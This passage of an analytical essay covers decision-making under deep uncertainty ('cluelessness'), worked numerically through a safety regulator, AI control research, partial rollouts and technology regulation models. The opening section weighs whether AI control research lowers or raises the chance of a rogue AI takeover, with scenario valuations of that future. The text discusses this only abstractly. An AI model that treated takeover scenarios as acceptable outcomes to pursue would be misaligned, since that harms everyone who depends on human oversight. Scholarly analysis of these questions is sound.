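| Benevolent humans in permanent control | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans in permanent control | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
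| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | | −0.0122 |

In both cases the programme works as its designers intend and makes a rogue AI takeover two percentage points less likely. Its expected value is positive only if the future under benevolent humans is worth more than 1.42. DiGiovanni's range for that future's value is 0.2 to 2, so the programme's expected value could be positive or negative.

The result also depends on giving the rogue AI future a value of 0.7. If that future were worth nothing, the programme would be worth +0.0198 with the first set of values and +0.0018 with the second. With these changes in probability, the programme has a negative value only if a world run by rogue AI is worth at least about half as much as one run by benevolent humans. The second set of values makes the rogue AI world worth more than three times as much, which some people will find absurd. DiGiovanni allows it on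 the grounds that nobody knows how much the two kinds of ruler would differ in how carefully they reflected on their values or how well they cooperated with others.

Besides doubting whether an outcome is good, we can doubt whether the policy brings it about. In another of DiGiovanni's pairs, the values stay fixed, and the rogue AI future is worth zero. If the research lowers the chance of that future by 0.005, the programme is worth +0.0005. If it raises the chance by 0.005, at the expense of other futures worth 0.5, the programme is worth −0.0045. Research meant to control AI could raise the chance by speeding up AI development or making companies complacent.

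A policy can fail because it doesn't produce the intended outcome or because that outcome isn't good. The regulator is sure that fewer injuries are better, but unsure whether the safety rule will reduce them. A trial of the rule could reduce that doubt, whereas no trial of AI control methods could show how good a civilisation run by benevolent humans would be in a million years.

DiGiovanni calls the numbers behind the table wild guesses, so the example shows what would follow from ranges this wide, not that the research has an unknown sign. Taking the middle of every range gives the programme a value of about +0.0019. Roughly +0.0016 of this comes from the "anything else" row, which people understand least, so someone who trusted this average would be relying mainly on a guess about futures they had not described.

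### Do unknown effects cancel out?

MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, accepts that any action may do great harm through remote chains of events. But it may also do more good than anyone expected, and he thinks these possibilities cancel out, leaving the effects people can estimate. Greaves gives the same answer for simple cluelessness. The dispute is about whether this answer also works when people have some reason to expect the effects to be good or bad.

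DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the net direction of the unknown effects does not make them balanced. Suppose the regulator discovers that the safety rule will lead some operators to use an untested chemical. The regulator now has reason to reconsider what else it has missed, so it can't keep assuming that the remaining unknown effects are balanced. One reader objected that people should be able to use such evidence to work out which way to correct their estimates. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and that it is unclear how to combine it.

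This reply works against anyone who counts unknown effects as zero no matter what they learn. It is less effective against someone who uses a single probability, because that person can expect a net effect of zero now and revise that estimate after a discovery. The remaining dispute is whether zero was a reasonable or an arbitrary starting point, which is the earlier disagreement about single probabilities.

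Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that unawareness raises a new problem, because people lack information about outcomes under ordinary uncertainty too and still manage to trade them off. DiGiovanni answers that a gambler can at least say what the outcomes are. But people can rarely do that in real decisions. The regulator's "activity moves to less careful operators" also covers many different outcomes, and a range of values for it may still be narrow enough to use. This case seems to differ from the AI example mainly in degree.

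### Can an informed guess be good enough?

Gregory Lewis points out that good forecasters can give useful probabilities for complicated political events after very little thought, without tracing every cause. Their guesses about which actions do more good might therefore also be better than chance. Even a slight advantage over chance would make the guesses worth following. If a guess is right with probability q and the stakes are the same either way, the expected gain from following it is 2q − 1 times the stakes, which is positive whenever q is above one half.

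DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence about q for total consequences, because nobody has observed them. Success at political forecasting is some reason to think q is above one half, but the biases that affect which considerations people notice may also affect their guesses. If the evidence allows any q from 0.48 to 0.52, the expected gain ranges from −4% to +4% of the stakes. Microsoft's contest also counts against assuming that skill transfers easily, because the contestants worked with familiar web pages and a clear measure of success and still did slightly worse than guessing on average.

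Lewis's *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2021) argues instead that people who feel clueless have single probabilities that are fragile, meaning that more thought or evidence would probably change them a lot. People can still act on a fragile probability if they have to decide today. Lewis also thinks that people make better decisions with single probabilities than with ranges of probabilities.

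DiGiovanni considers this last claim circular. Showing that a method leads to better decisions on average requires averaging over some collection of decisions, and the weights in that average amount to a precise probability distribution. This is a fair reply when the decision concerns all future welfare, since no one will ever score the results. It is weaker for injuries over the next ten years, because researchers can score those forecasts. If people who use single probabilities do better on many similar questions, a regulator has good reason to do the same.

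Some critics accept imprecision but deny that it is severe enough to leave everything unranked. Greaves and MacAskill write that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate the ways such work could backfire. Under maximality, a single reasonable distribution on which the work does net harm is enough to leave it unranked against doing nothing. The second set of values in the table would be enough if it were reasonable, but there is no agreed test of reasonableness, and a critic who finds those values absurd can exclude them.

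### Would the argument condemn ordinary choices?

Richard Ngo objects that even simple decisions involve things people haven't thought of and models they can't make precise. If unawareness makes outcomes in the distant future incomparable, it might do the same to options for lunch. DiGiovanni replies that comparisons break down when they start to depend on arbitrary choices about details. Someone deciding whether to eat a sandwich understands the mechanisms fairly well and has a long record of eating sandwiches safely, and no plausible way of filling in the details makes the sandwich likely to be lethal.

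That protects ordinary choices only when people judge them by ordinary goals. If the sandwich also changes the identities of future generations, its total consequences are as hard to estimate as those of any other choice. DiGiovanni accepts this and told a reader that people are probably clueless about any two actions from an impartial point of view. That would include the choice between torturing somebody and giving to charity. Impartial concern for total welfare would then not forbid the torture, although rules against cruelty still would.

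Many people will take this as a reason to reject one of the premises, even if they can't say which. Richard Yetter Chappell and Mogensen suggest that some actions are obviously better than others by impartial standards. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can directly perceive the balance of total consequences, so a judgement about it can be no better supported than beliefs about those consequences. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the worry to radical scepticism about the external world. If people had to give up every conclusion they couldn't prove to a sceptic, they would have almost no beliefs left.

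The comparison with scepticism about the senses is helpful up to a point. People are entitled to trust their senses without first refuting the sceptic, and they may be entitled to some moral judgements in the same way. But their senses constantly give them feedback about nearby objects, and they get no such feedback about the total consequences of an act. A person could reasonably be sure that torture is wrong but much less sure that the reason has anything to do with the welfare of people a million years from now.

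Critics also point out, correctly, that everyone has to choose something, but this doesn't supply a reason for either option. Someone who can't compare two charities by their total consequences can still choose between them out of loyalty or compassion, or because one of them helps people now.

### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Most people respond to cluelessness by ignoring the effects they can't assess. Kollin and colleagues (2025) try to make this response precise in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. The decision-maker divides the consequences into units, such as the effects on each person, and sets aside, or "brackets", those whose direction is unclear. The difficulty is deciding which units or groups of units to set aside, because different choices can lead to opposite decisions.

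Suppose a new rule costs an operator 5 units and moves some dangerous work from one of two towns to the other. The regulator has no idea which town will get the work. One resident of each town will be affected.

| | If the work leaves the northern town | If the work leaves the southern town |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | −5 | −5 |
| Northern resident | +20 | −10 |
| Southern resident | −10 | +20 |
| Total | +5 | +5 |

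Bottom-up bracketing considers each person separately. The rule is bad for the operator and has an unclear effect on each resident, so the regulator sets the residents aside and rejects the rule. Top-down bracketing starts with groups and follows the effect on the largest group for which the rule is clearly good or bad. The rule is clearly good for all three people together, so the regulator adopts it.

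Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up form, which can recommend an option that is worse under every distribution, as it does here. An essay published under the name Impartial Partially, which shared second prize in a 2026 competition on cluelessness, defends the bottom-up form. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the essay argues that reasons for altruism come from individual people. On this view, only the operator has a definite complaint, so nobody should override that complaint for the sake of a total.

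Mogensen, one of the judges, was not fully convinced, because the verdict may depend on how one identifies people. In the example, suppose the regulator gives one name to whichever resident gains 20 and another to whichever loses 10. Both effects are now certain, so under bottom-up bracketing they count along with the operator's loss, and the regulator should adopt the rule after all.

Considering people separately can also leave out a harm that everyone expects. Suppose a company could save a little money by burying waste that will probably injure somebody in a hundred years. If the regulator can't tell whether burying it would make that person's life better or worse overall, because of its other distant effects, bottom-up bracketing leaves out the injury but counts the saving. Dividing lives into shorter periods would count the injury too. DiGiovanni finds moments of a person's life a more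 plausible unit than whole lives, but the choice of unit is a further assumption that can change the verdict.

Both forms of bracketing can produce cyclic rankings. In the next table, the expected value of each "unclear" entry could be anywhere from −10 to +10, independently of the others.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0 | Unclear |
| Second person | Unclear | 1 | 0 |
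| Third person | 0 | Unclear | 1 |

Between A and B, only the first person has a clear preference, and any larger group's preference is unclear, so A ranks above B. By the same reasoning, B ranks above C, and C ranks above A. Someone who followed these rankings one pair at a time would be open to a money pump. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having the decision-maker commit to a plan and keep to it.

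A more practical problem is that bracketing may seldom help. Aldred and Tremlett report that DiGiovanni doubts the best-motivated versions would guide action. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation may be clearly good for some people in the far future and clearly bad for others, with no way to tell which group has more at stake. Bracketing does not remove those effects, because it is clear whether each person is helped or harmed.

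### Ruling out options that are never best

The essay on bracketing was an entry in a competition that began in June 2026. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited criticism of DiGiovanni's argument and offered $7,000 in ordinary prizes, plus up to $50,000 for an entry that solved the problem or moved the debate decisively. They received 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, did not award the large prize and said that the winning essays had not changed their minds significantly. Since DiGiovanni wrote the argument and Mogensen had defended a related one, the judges' verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

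Suppose nobody has any idea whether a certain claim is true. You can take a gamble that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, take one that saves 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Saving one life for certain does better in expectation than the first gamble if the claim is very unlikely, and better than the second if it is very likely. But whatever the claim's probability, at least one of the gambles does better than the certain option. In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Elliott Thornley calls such an option nowhere-optimal. If you toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles, you save 50 lives in expectation, whatever the probability.

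The milder safety rule, which averts 19 units of harm if it works and adds 31 if it backfires, has the same weakness. Its expected value is 50p − 31, where p is the chance of success. Tossing a coin between the original rule and no rule is worth:

0.5 × (100p − 60) + 0.5 × 0 = 50p − 30

The coin toss is one unit better than the milder rule for every value of p, so maximality ranks it higher. Under standard assumptions, if an option is not optimal for any value of p, some mixture of this kind is better than it. Thornley concludes that people can be justified in preferring one action to another even if all of DiGiovanni's premises are true.

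This refutes the conclusion about total consequences only if some option is nowhere-optimal when all consequences count. Thornley suggested giving exactly $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, arguing that no amount of reflection could show that $5 was better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A reader objected to this test because the three gifts might be equally good, in which case $5 would be no worse than the others, though never the only best option. Thornley agreed that the test fails. The remaining question is whether reflection could ever put an option first or equal first, which Thornley admits is much harder to answer.

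Thornley also proposes that people avoid nowhere-optimal options and pick one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution in the set. No other option can beat it under every distribution. People can find such an option by maximising expected value with the probabilities they would give if they had to name numbers.

Like Levi's E-admissibility, this rules out the milder rule but permits the regulator to adopt the original rule or make no change.

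Clifton praises the essay but thinks that being best under one distribution is very weak support for an option, because the same option may be terrible under another. Clifton is reluctant to let such support override other moral views, and doubts that people can identify such options among the huge number of real possibilities. Clifton also dislikes being required to prefer the coin toss. Once the coin lands, the regulator will have either the original rule or no rule, and maximality ranks neither above the milder rule. The sweetened gamble raised the same conflict between ranking gambles and ranking their results. Thornley accepts that the preference looks odd, but points out that rejecting it means denying that an option is better even when it has higher expected utility under every distribution.

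### Degrees of justification

Magnus Vinding shared second prize for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which criticises maximality for being all or nothing. Suppose an action's expected value runs from just below zero to +1,000,000. Maximality does not rank it above doing nothing, but a minute improvement at the lower end makes it strictly better. Vinding thinks that reasons should count gradually, and offers this simple measure for a range that runs from a low value l to a high value h, with zero in between:

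D = (h + l) / (h − l)

D is the share of the range above zero minus the share below it. It is 1 when the whole range is above zero and −1 when the whole range is below. The safety rule's range is −10 to +15, so its D is 15/25 − 10/25, or 0.2, which is weak support for adoption.

The difference from maximality is clearest when an analyst looks further ahead. Suppose a policy has a definite benefit of 5 units, and each extra decade considered widens its range by one unit in both directions. Under maximality, the policy is better than nothing for periods shorter than 50 years and unranked for longer ones. Under Vinding's measure, support for the policy falls to about 0.83 at 60 years, 0.5 at a century and 0.05 at a thousand years.

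This avoids the sudden jump, but outliers still influence D because it depends only on the two ends of the range. If one adviser puts the safety rule's chance of success at 0.4, the range becomes −20 to +15 and D becomes −0.14, even if every other adviser puts the chance at 0.75. Vinding offers the measure as an illustration and says better ones may exist.

For comparisons between two uncertain actions, Vinding takes the difference between the midpoints of their ranges and divides it by the sum of half their widths. Clifton objects that this comparison can change sign when both actions acquire the same background consequences. The discussion of the essay includes an example with four extreme distributions:

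| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Action B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A has the higher midpoint before the background consequences are added, and B has the higher midpoint after, even though the background adds the same amount to both actions under each distribution. Vinding thinks this change may be reasonable, because the background changes the range of total results differently for the two actions. This is hard to accept for a regulator, whose choice between two rules could depend on events in another country that neither rule affects. Clifton would start from the midpoint of the differences between the actions, which background consequences can't change, but that method can rank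 actions in a cycle.

The judges had other reservations. Mogensen notes that under maximality one action either is or isn't preferable to another, and wishes Vinding had explained what it means for an action to be preferable to a degree. Clifton and DiGiovanni suspect that the ends of the ranges are too vague to support even a degree of preference when all consequences count. Vinding replies that vagueness would then leave only the close cases undecided, whereas maximality leaves far more undecided. Whether important choices about the distant future are close cases depends on the ranges, which nobody can reliably estimate.

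### How far ahead does a decision-maker have to look?

Lenman's objection, Mogensen's result about charities and DiGiovanni's conclusion all depend on counting consequences without limit. DiGiovanni acknowledges this, writing that the argument affects impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values, but not duties such as honesty. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, another entry in the competition, distinguishes consequences that people have some idea about from those beyond a "cluelessness horizon". Deaths from malaria over the next five years are well within that horizon, and judged by those deaths, the bednets are clearly better than the wishes.

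Other results do not depend on an unlimited time horizon. Even a ten-year safety rule can be left unranked if the range of probabilities includes the break-even probability. The coin toss beats the milder rule over any period in which those figures hold. Bracketing can produce cycles whenever enough of the effects are unclear.

A regulator whose legal duty is to reduce harm from an activity over the next 20 years can therefore make the comparison, though it still has to allow for unforeseen effects within those 20 years. These would have to add more than 5 units of harm on average to reverse the original +5. If there is a 5% chance of an important effect that nobody has thought of, that effect would have to average more than 100 units of harm, which is all the harm the activity causes without the rule. A rule that could cause a disaster might meet that condition. For most rules, the measured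 results of similar rules are a useful check because they already include effects that nobody predicted.

The answer may be unclear even over a short period. DiGiovanni argues that the number of unfamiliar mechanisms at work matters, not the number of years. Events could be harder to predict over 10 years of rapid AI development than over 50 years of road building.

The choice of horizon also needs a justification. A safety agency can point to its mandate, but a philanthropist who cares equally about people in all centuries cannot adopt a 20-year limit just because it makes the calculation possible. They must decide which part of DiGiovanni's argument to reject, and DiGiovanni points out that this choice has practical consequences. If they think unclear effects can legitimately be set aside, they should probably favour causes with nearer benefits. Trusting best guesses about the whole future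 would instead require them to include strange and speculative considerations, even when these count against a policy that looks obviously good.

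## When is it better to learn first or act in part?

A regulator that has settled how far ahead to look may not have to decide today. It could commission a study first, try the rule on part of the industry, or adopt it on terms that change as evidence comes in. Each option has drawbacks, and the regulator can estimate roughly how much each is worth.

### The value of knowing the sign

Suppose somebody could tell the regulator, without error, whether the safety rule would work. There is a 0.65 chance that the answer is yes, in which case the regulator adopts the rule and averts 40 units of harm. If the answer is no, it changes nothing. Before hearing the answer, the regulator can expect:

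0.65 × 40 + 0.35 × 0 = 26

Adopting the rule today has an expected value of 5, and learning first whether it would backfire raises that to 26. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 26 − 5 = 21, about four times as much as adopting the rule today. This equals the expected loss from backfiring, 0.35 × 60, which the regulator could then avoid. Analysts call this amount the expected value of perfect information, and no real study can be worth more.

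Real studies make mistakes. Suppose one gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the rule works. Bayes' rule gives the regulator's new probability after each result:

| Study's result | Probability of this result | Chance that the rule works | Value of adopting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59 | 0.52 / 0.59 = 0.88 | +28.1 |
| Unfavourable | 0.13 + 0.28 = 0.41 | 0.13 / 0.41 = 0.32 | −28.3 |

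The regulator adopts the rule only after a favourable result, so it can expect 0.59 × 28.1, or 16.6. Without the study it could expect 5, so the study is worth 11.6.

A study that was right only 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because the regulator would adopt the rule whatever the result. Even after an unfavourable result, the chance of success would be just above the break-even of 0.6. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) recommend doing a study if its value exceeds its cost, and suggest choosing the sample size that maximises the difference.

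The 11.6 depends on the 80%, which depends on the causal model. For example, a study that missed displacement could look informative but be worth nothing.

### When the effect is a matter of degree

Often the question is how large an effect is, as well as which sign it has. If the regulator's uncertainty about a policy's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, perfect information is worth:

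σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ(−z) is the area of the tail more than z standard deviations below the mean. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace the underlying formula to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s. With a standard deviation of 20, it gives:

| Expected value of the policy | Value of perfect information |
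|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 |
| +5 or −5 | 5.7 |
| +20 or −20 | 1.7 |
| +40 or −40 | 0.2 |

For a given spread, information is most valuable when the expected value is zero, because the best choice on present evidence then has an even chance of being wrong. Moving the expected value one unit further from zero lowers the value of information by Φ(−|μ|/σ), the chance that the present choice is wrong. At an expected value of +40, that chance is only about 2%, so a study is unlikely to change the decision.

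The safety rule's +5 had a standard error of about 20, so the value of perfect information in the table is 5.7, well below the 21 calculated above. The 5.7 is lower because it covers only learning the true chance of success, perhaps by studying many similar rules. A regulator who knew that this chance was exactly 0.65 would still not know whether this particular rule would work, and could gain the rest of the 21 only from evidence about the rule itself.

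Information can be worth little even when the mean is near zero. When the regulator combined the +5 estimate with the record of similar rules, the estimate moved to −0.65, but its standard deviation fell to about 4.9. Perfect information about the rule's expected value is now worth only 1.6, because the record has already removed most of the uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues extend the formula to three options and apply it to a Canadian trial that gave 449 patients with chronic lung disease one, two or three inhaled drugs. With a year of healthy life valued at $50,000, the single drug looked best, but it was best in only 80% of resampled datasets. Removing all the uncertainty would have been worth about $1,000 per patient, so if the choice affected 10,000 future patients, further research on it could be worth at most about $10 million. The formula can mislead when the uncertainty isn't normally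 distributed, for example when a policy carries a small chance of disaster.

### Irreversible choices

None of this shows that the regulator should wait. If it can repeal the rule without any loss, it can adopt the rule now and gain the expected benefit while studying the effects. Learning first makes sense mainly when the regulator can't fully undo what it does.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made this argument in 1974. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much future generations will value it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a version with two periods. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in each period, with (1) for developed land and (0) for wild land. Once developed, the land stays developed. The two choices are worth:

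Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]

Preserve now: B₁(0) + E[max(B₂(0), B₂(1))]

The maximum appears only in the second line because only someone who has preserved the land can still choose. A conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces it with the better of the two averages, as if the owner had to fix the second-period plan today. Fisher admits to having done this too. It undervalues preservation by:

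E[max(B₂(0), B₂(1))] − max(E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]) ≥ 0

This difference is the option value. It does not depend on risk aversion, and it is never negative, for the same mathematical reason that the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Fisher shows that it equals the value Dixit and Pindyck assign to a firm's option to postpone an investment.

Suppose half of the safety rule's effects occur in each of two periods, and everyone learns at the end of the first whether the rule works.

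| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | +2.5 | +2.5 | +5 |
| Wait, then adopt only if the rule would work | 0 | 0.65 × 20 = +13 | +13 |
| Adopt now, and repeal at no cost if it backfires | +2.5 | +13 | +15.5 |

If operators who leave never return, the first row applies and the regulator should wait. An analyst who ignored learning would have valued waiting at only 2.5, so the option value is 10.5. If repeal fully restores the old situation, the third row applies and the regulator should adopt now. Between these cases, suppose a share s of the second-period harm persists after repeal. Adopting now is then worth 15.5 − 10.5s, and waiting is better when s exceeds about 0.24.

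Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. An industry may grow too powerful to regulate, or a legislature that would pass the rule this year may lose the next election. If the regulator can adopt a rule only now but can freely repeal it later, it should adopt even some rules that have a negative expected value in the ordinary calculation. With a 0.5 chance of success, that calculation gives −10. But the regulator keeps the rule only if it works, so the expected value is −5 in the first period and 0.5 × 20 = 10 in the second. The total is +5, and the break-even probability falls from 0.6 to about 0.43.

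The OECD notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible, as when a country invests in fishing boats that can't be used for anything else. If the regulator can neither repeal the rule nor adopt it later, information that arrives after the decision has no value to it, and the comparison is again between +5 and zero.

### Adopting a rule in part

Arrow and Fisher considered a choice between developing the land and leaving it alone. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* points out that some conclusions change when intermediate levels are possible, as they are for many policies. Manski's *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008) argues that a choice between an existing policy and a new one is better framed as a choice of how many people should get each.

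Return to the regulator whose evidence allows any expected value from −10 to +15. Suppose it applies the rule to a share f of the industry, and the effect is proportional. If the true value is −10, it regrets having adopted the rule at all, and its regret is 10f. If the true value is +15, it regrets the part it left out, and its regret is 15(1 − f). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

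10f = 15(1 − f), so f = 15/25 = 0.6

The largest regret is then 6, compared with 10 for full adoption and 15 for no adoption. For any range from l to h with zero in between, the best share to adopt is h/(h − l), the fraction of the range that lies above zero.

A risk-neutral regulator with a single probability should still adopt the whole rule, and a maxmin regulator should adopt none of it, because adopting any share has a worst case below zero. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that when data can only bound an effect, maxmin rules keep the status quo regardless of the data. The case for adopting 0.6 of the rule therefore depends on caring about regret. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) also justifies fractions, but it measures regret differently.

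Manski recognises two exceptions. One is a moral objection to treating similar people differently. The other is a large fixed cost. If running two sets of rules side by side costs c units, the largest regret from splitting becomes 6 + c, and full adoption is better when c is above 4.

### Adopting in part to learn

A partial rollout can also produce evidence, and this appeals to risk-neutral regulators too. Take the two-period example again, with no way back for operators already under the rule, but suppose now that nobody learns anything unless some operators adopt it. If a share f adopts in the first period and reveals the truth, the total value is:

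2.5f + 13 − 10.5f = 13 − 8f

The first term is the first-period benefit. The 13 comes from extending the rule to everyone if it works, and the last term is the expected harm to operators stuck with a rule that backfires. A pilot covering a tenth of the industry is worth 12.2, compared with 5 for immediate full adoption. If the pilot correctly shows whether the rule works only 80% of the time, it is still worth about 8.

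Someone who uses a partial rollout to learn will usually want a smaller one than someone who uses it to limit regret. The 60% rollout would be worth only 8.2 here, even if its results were perfectly accurate, because it exposes more operators to possible harm than are needed to get the evidence. But a very small pilot may produce too little data, so the best size depends on how quickly accuracy improves as more operators are included.

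The regulator should choose the first operators at random, because results from volunteers may not apply to other operators. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) similarly criticises much research on natural experiments for estimating effects in whatever group happened to receive a treatment, since that group may differ from the population that a policy would affect.

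Randomising a policy across part of a population can't reveal effects that appear only at full scale. Regulating a tenth of an industry may leave prices unchanged, while regulating all of it could raise them enough to attract foreign producers whom the regulator can't inspect. Some policies also can't be limited to a randomly chosen group, such as signing a treaty or publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus.

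Spillovers between groups cause a further problem. Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, assumes that treatment is "individualistic", so that what happens to one person does not depend on how others are treated. Displacement breaks this assumption. Suppose full coverage would avert 15 units of harm, but under partial coverage dangerous work moves to the uncovered operators, so that the rule's value at coverage f is:

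15f − 40f(1 − f)

The rule is worth −2.1 at 10% coverage and −2.5 at 50%. A regulator who measured total harm correctly in the pilot and then abandoned the rule would lose a policy worth +15.

### Rules that change with the evidence

A regulator can leave part of the decision for later by writing into the rule the conditions under which it will tighten or lapse. Suppose repeal would cost 5 units and no further evidence is likely. The regulator should repeal the rule when 100p − 60 falls below −5, which happens when p, the chance of success, drops below 0.55. If p starts at 0.65, reaching that threshold would take evidence about one and a half times as likely if the rule is backfiring as if it is working. Engineers and economists can discuss what such evidence would look like before anyone has a stake in the result.

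If the evidence never arrives, the default determines whether the policy continues. If Illinois had written its law on prison tours to expire unless there was evidence of benefit, legislators would at least have had to look at the trials of Scared Straight. The same provision would be dangerous for a rule against rare disasters, since years without a disaster might show that the rule was working, or only that disasters are rare. Operators may also respond to the trigger itself, for instance by reporting fewer accidents during a review.

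Medical researchers have begun to write such conditions into trials. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* describes a trial in which researchers pause at set points to calculate whether continuing is worth the cost. Since real data can't be worth more than perfect information, they can stop as soon as even perfect information would be worth less than the next stage costs.

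### Regulating a technology while learning about it

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies these ideas to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may be the kind that eventually causes a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage that grows with the technology's capabilities, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers its estimate of the risk, however many sectors have adopted the technology.

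When the technology suits all sectors equally well, a risk-neutral planner should let a sector adopt it once:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the gain in output today, where Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies. On the right, μ is the current probability that the new technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster strikes if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket contains the long-run loss to a sector that can't switch back, whose damages are δ times its output. The discount rate is ρ, and g_N and g_O are the two technologies' growth rates.

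Adoption should therefore be gradual, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and it typically speeds up as confidence grows. To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. They also assume a 50% chance of being trapped and damages of one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

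Faster growth can delay adoption because it makes a disaster worse, and because a few lost years matter less when most of the benefits are far in the future. With a discount rate of 4%, raising g_N from 2.6% to 3.8% multiplies the damage term in the bracket by seven. But when damages are smaller than a sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption. Under the condition, the same increase in g_N shortens the safest sector's wait from about 18 years to 9 and lengthens the most dangerous sector's from about 43 years to 59.

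Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and perhaps in the wrong order across sectors, since a use that is disastrous for society may be very profitable. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems. A uniform tax delays adoption but can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors decide freely whether to adopt and bars the others until a set date. They prove that, in their model, some version of the sandbox always improves on no regulation, though the regulator has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

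The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrative, and they assume that people can learn about dangers without adoption. If dangers come to light only through use, people learn nothing about them by waiting. Gans (2024) extends the model by making learning depend on adoption, which gives a planner a reason to permit some early use, as in the pilot above.

In both cases everyone sees the same evidence, but in Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a firm learns privately as it develops a technology, and the regulator does not know what the firm might learn. Development can't be undone, and the firm always wants at least as much of it as the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a fixed fee combined with a hard limit on development gives the best worst case across every way the firm might learn.

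Below the limit, further development is untaxed, so the firm responds fully to bad news. If the firm wants to stop, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the next step of development does 40 units of good if the technology is safe and 60 of harm if it is not, but the firm bears only half the harm. The firm will continue if the chance of safety is above 30/70, or 0.43, while the regulator would want it to continue only if the chance is at least 0.6. Under an ordinary tax on development, the firm's estimate could stay between these two figures for a long time, with each step that caused no disaster reassuring it, and the regulator's possible losses are unbounded.

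A hard limit also stops a firm that has excellent reasons for confidence. The regulator can't make an exception, because under worst-case learning it can't tell a strongly optimistic firm from a weakly optimistic one. It can raise the limit only as its own beliefs change with learning, so how much good development it blocks depends largely on its expertise.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows learning by waiting as well as by doing. The best policy is now a cap that changes over time, set at the level the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly. A firm may go more slowly than the cap if it has bad news or expects to learn something soon, and this never leaves the regulator worse off on average. No other policy has a better worst case when the regulator is unsure both what the firm might learn and how far its interests differ from society's.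 When there are finitely many levels of technology, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to carry out at every later stage. This matters because firms have little reason to comply with a threat that the regulator would later prefer to abandon.

The 2024 and 2026 models both assume that the regulator can enforce the cap, and neither gives a number for it. Each model has only one firm and one regulator, so it leaves out the way the safety rule backfires, by moving development to a less careful rival. The theorems show how to regulate a firm that cannot leave, so a regulator would have to account for the risk of displacement separately.

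### Forecasts that depend on the decision

A regulator might hope to learn about a policy without trying it by asking forecasters, for example through a conditional prediction market. Traders bet on future harm in two markets, one for the case where the regulator adopts the policy and one for the case where it does not. The organisers then cancel the bets in the market for the case that did not happen. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed basing decisions on the difference between the two prices, a system he calls futarchy.

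The difference can have the wrong sign even if every trader is well informed. Suppose the industry is equally likely to be calm, with 80 units of harm ahead, or dangerous, with 120, and that the rule would avert 5 units on average in either case. The regulator has inside information and adopts the rule 80% of the time when the industry is dangerous, but 20% of the time when it is calm. Accurate forecasts would then be:

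If the regulator adopts the rule: 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 − 5 = 107

If it does not: 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 80 = 88

The rule appears to add 19 units of harm because adoption is evidence of danger, just as large kidney stones were more common among patients who had surgery. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of Tesla's board dismissing Elon Musk. Traders might expect a lower share price after a dismissal even if a new chief executive would do better, because the dismissal could reveal that the board's chair was hostile and planned other damaging steps.

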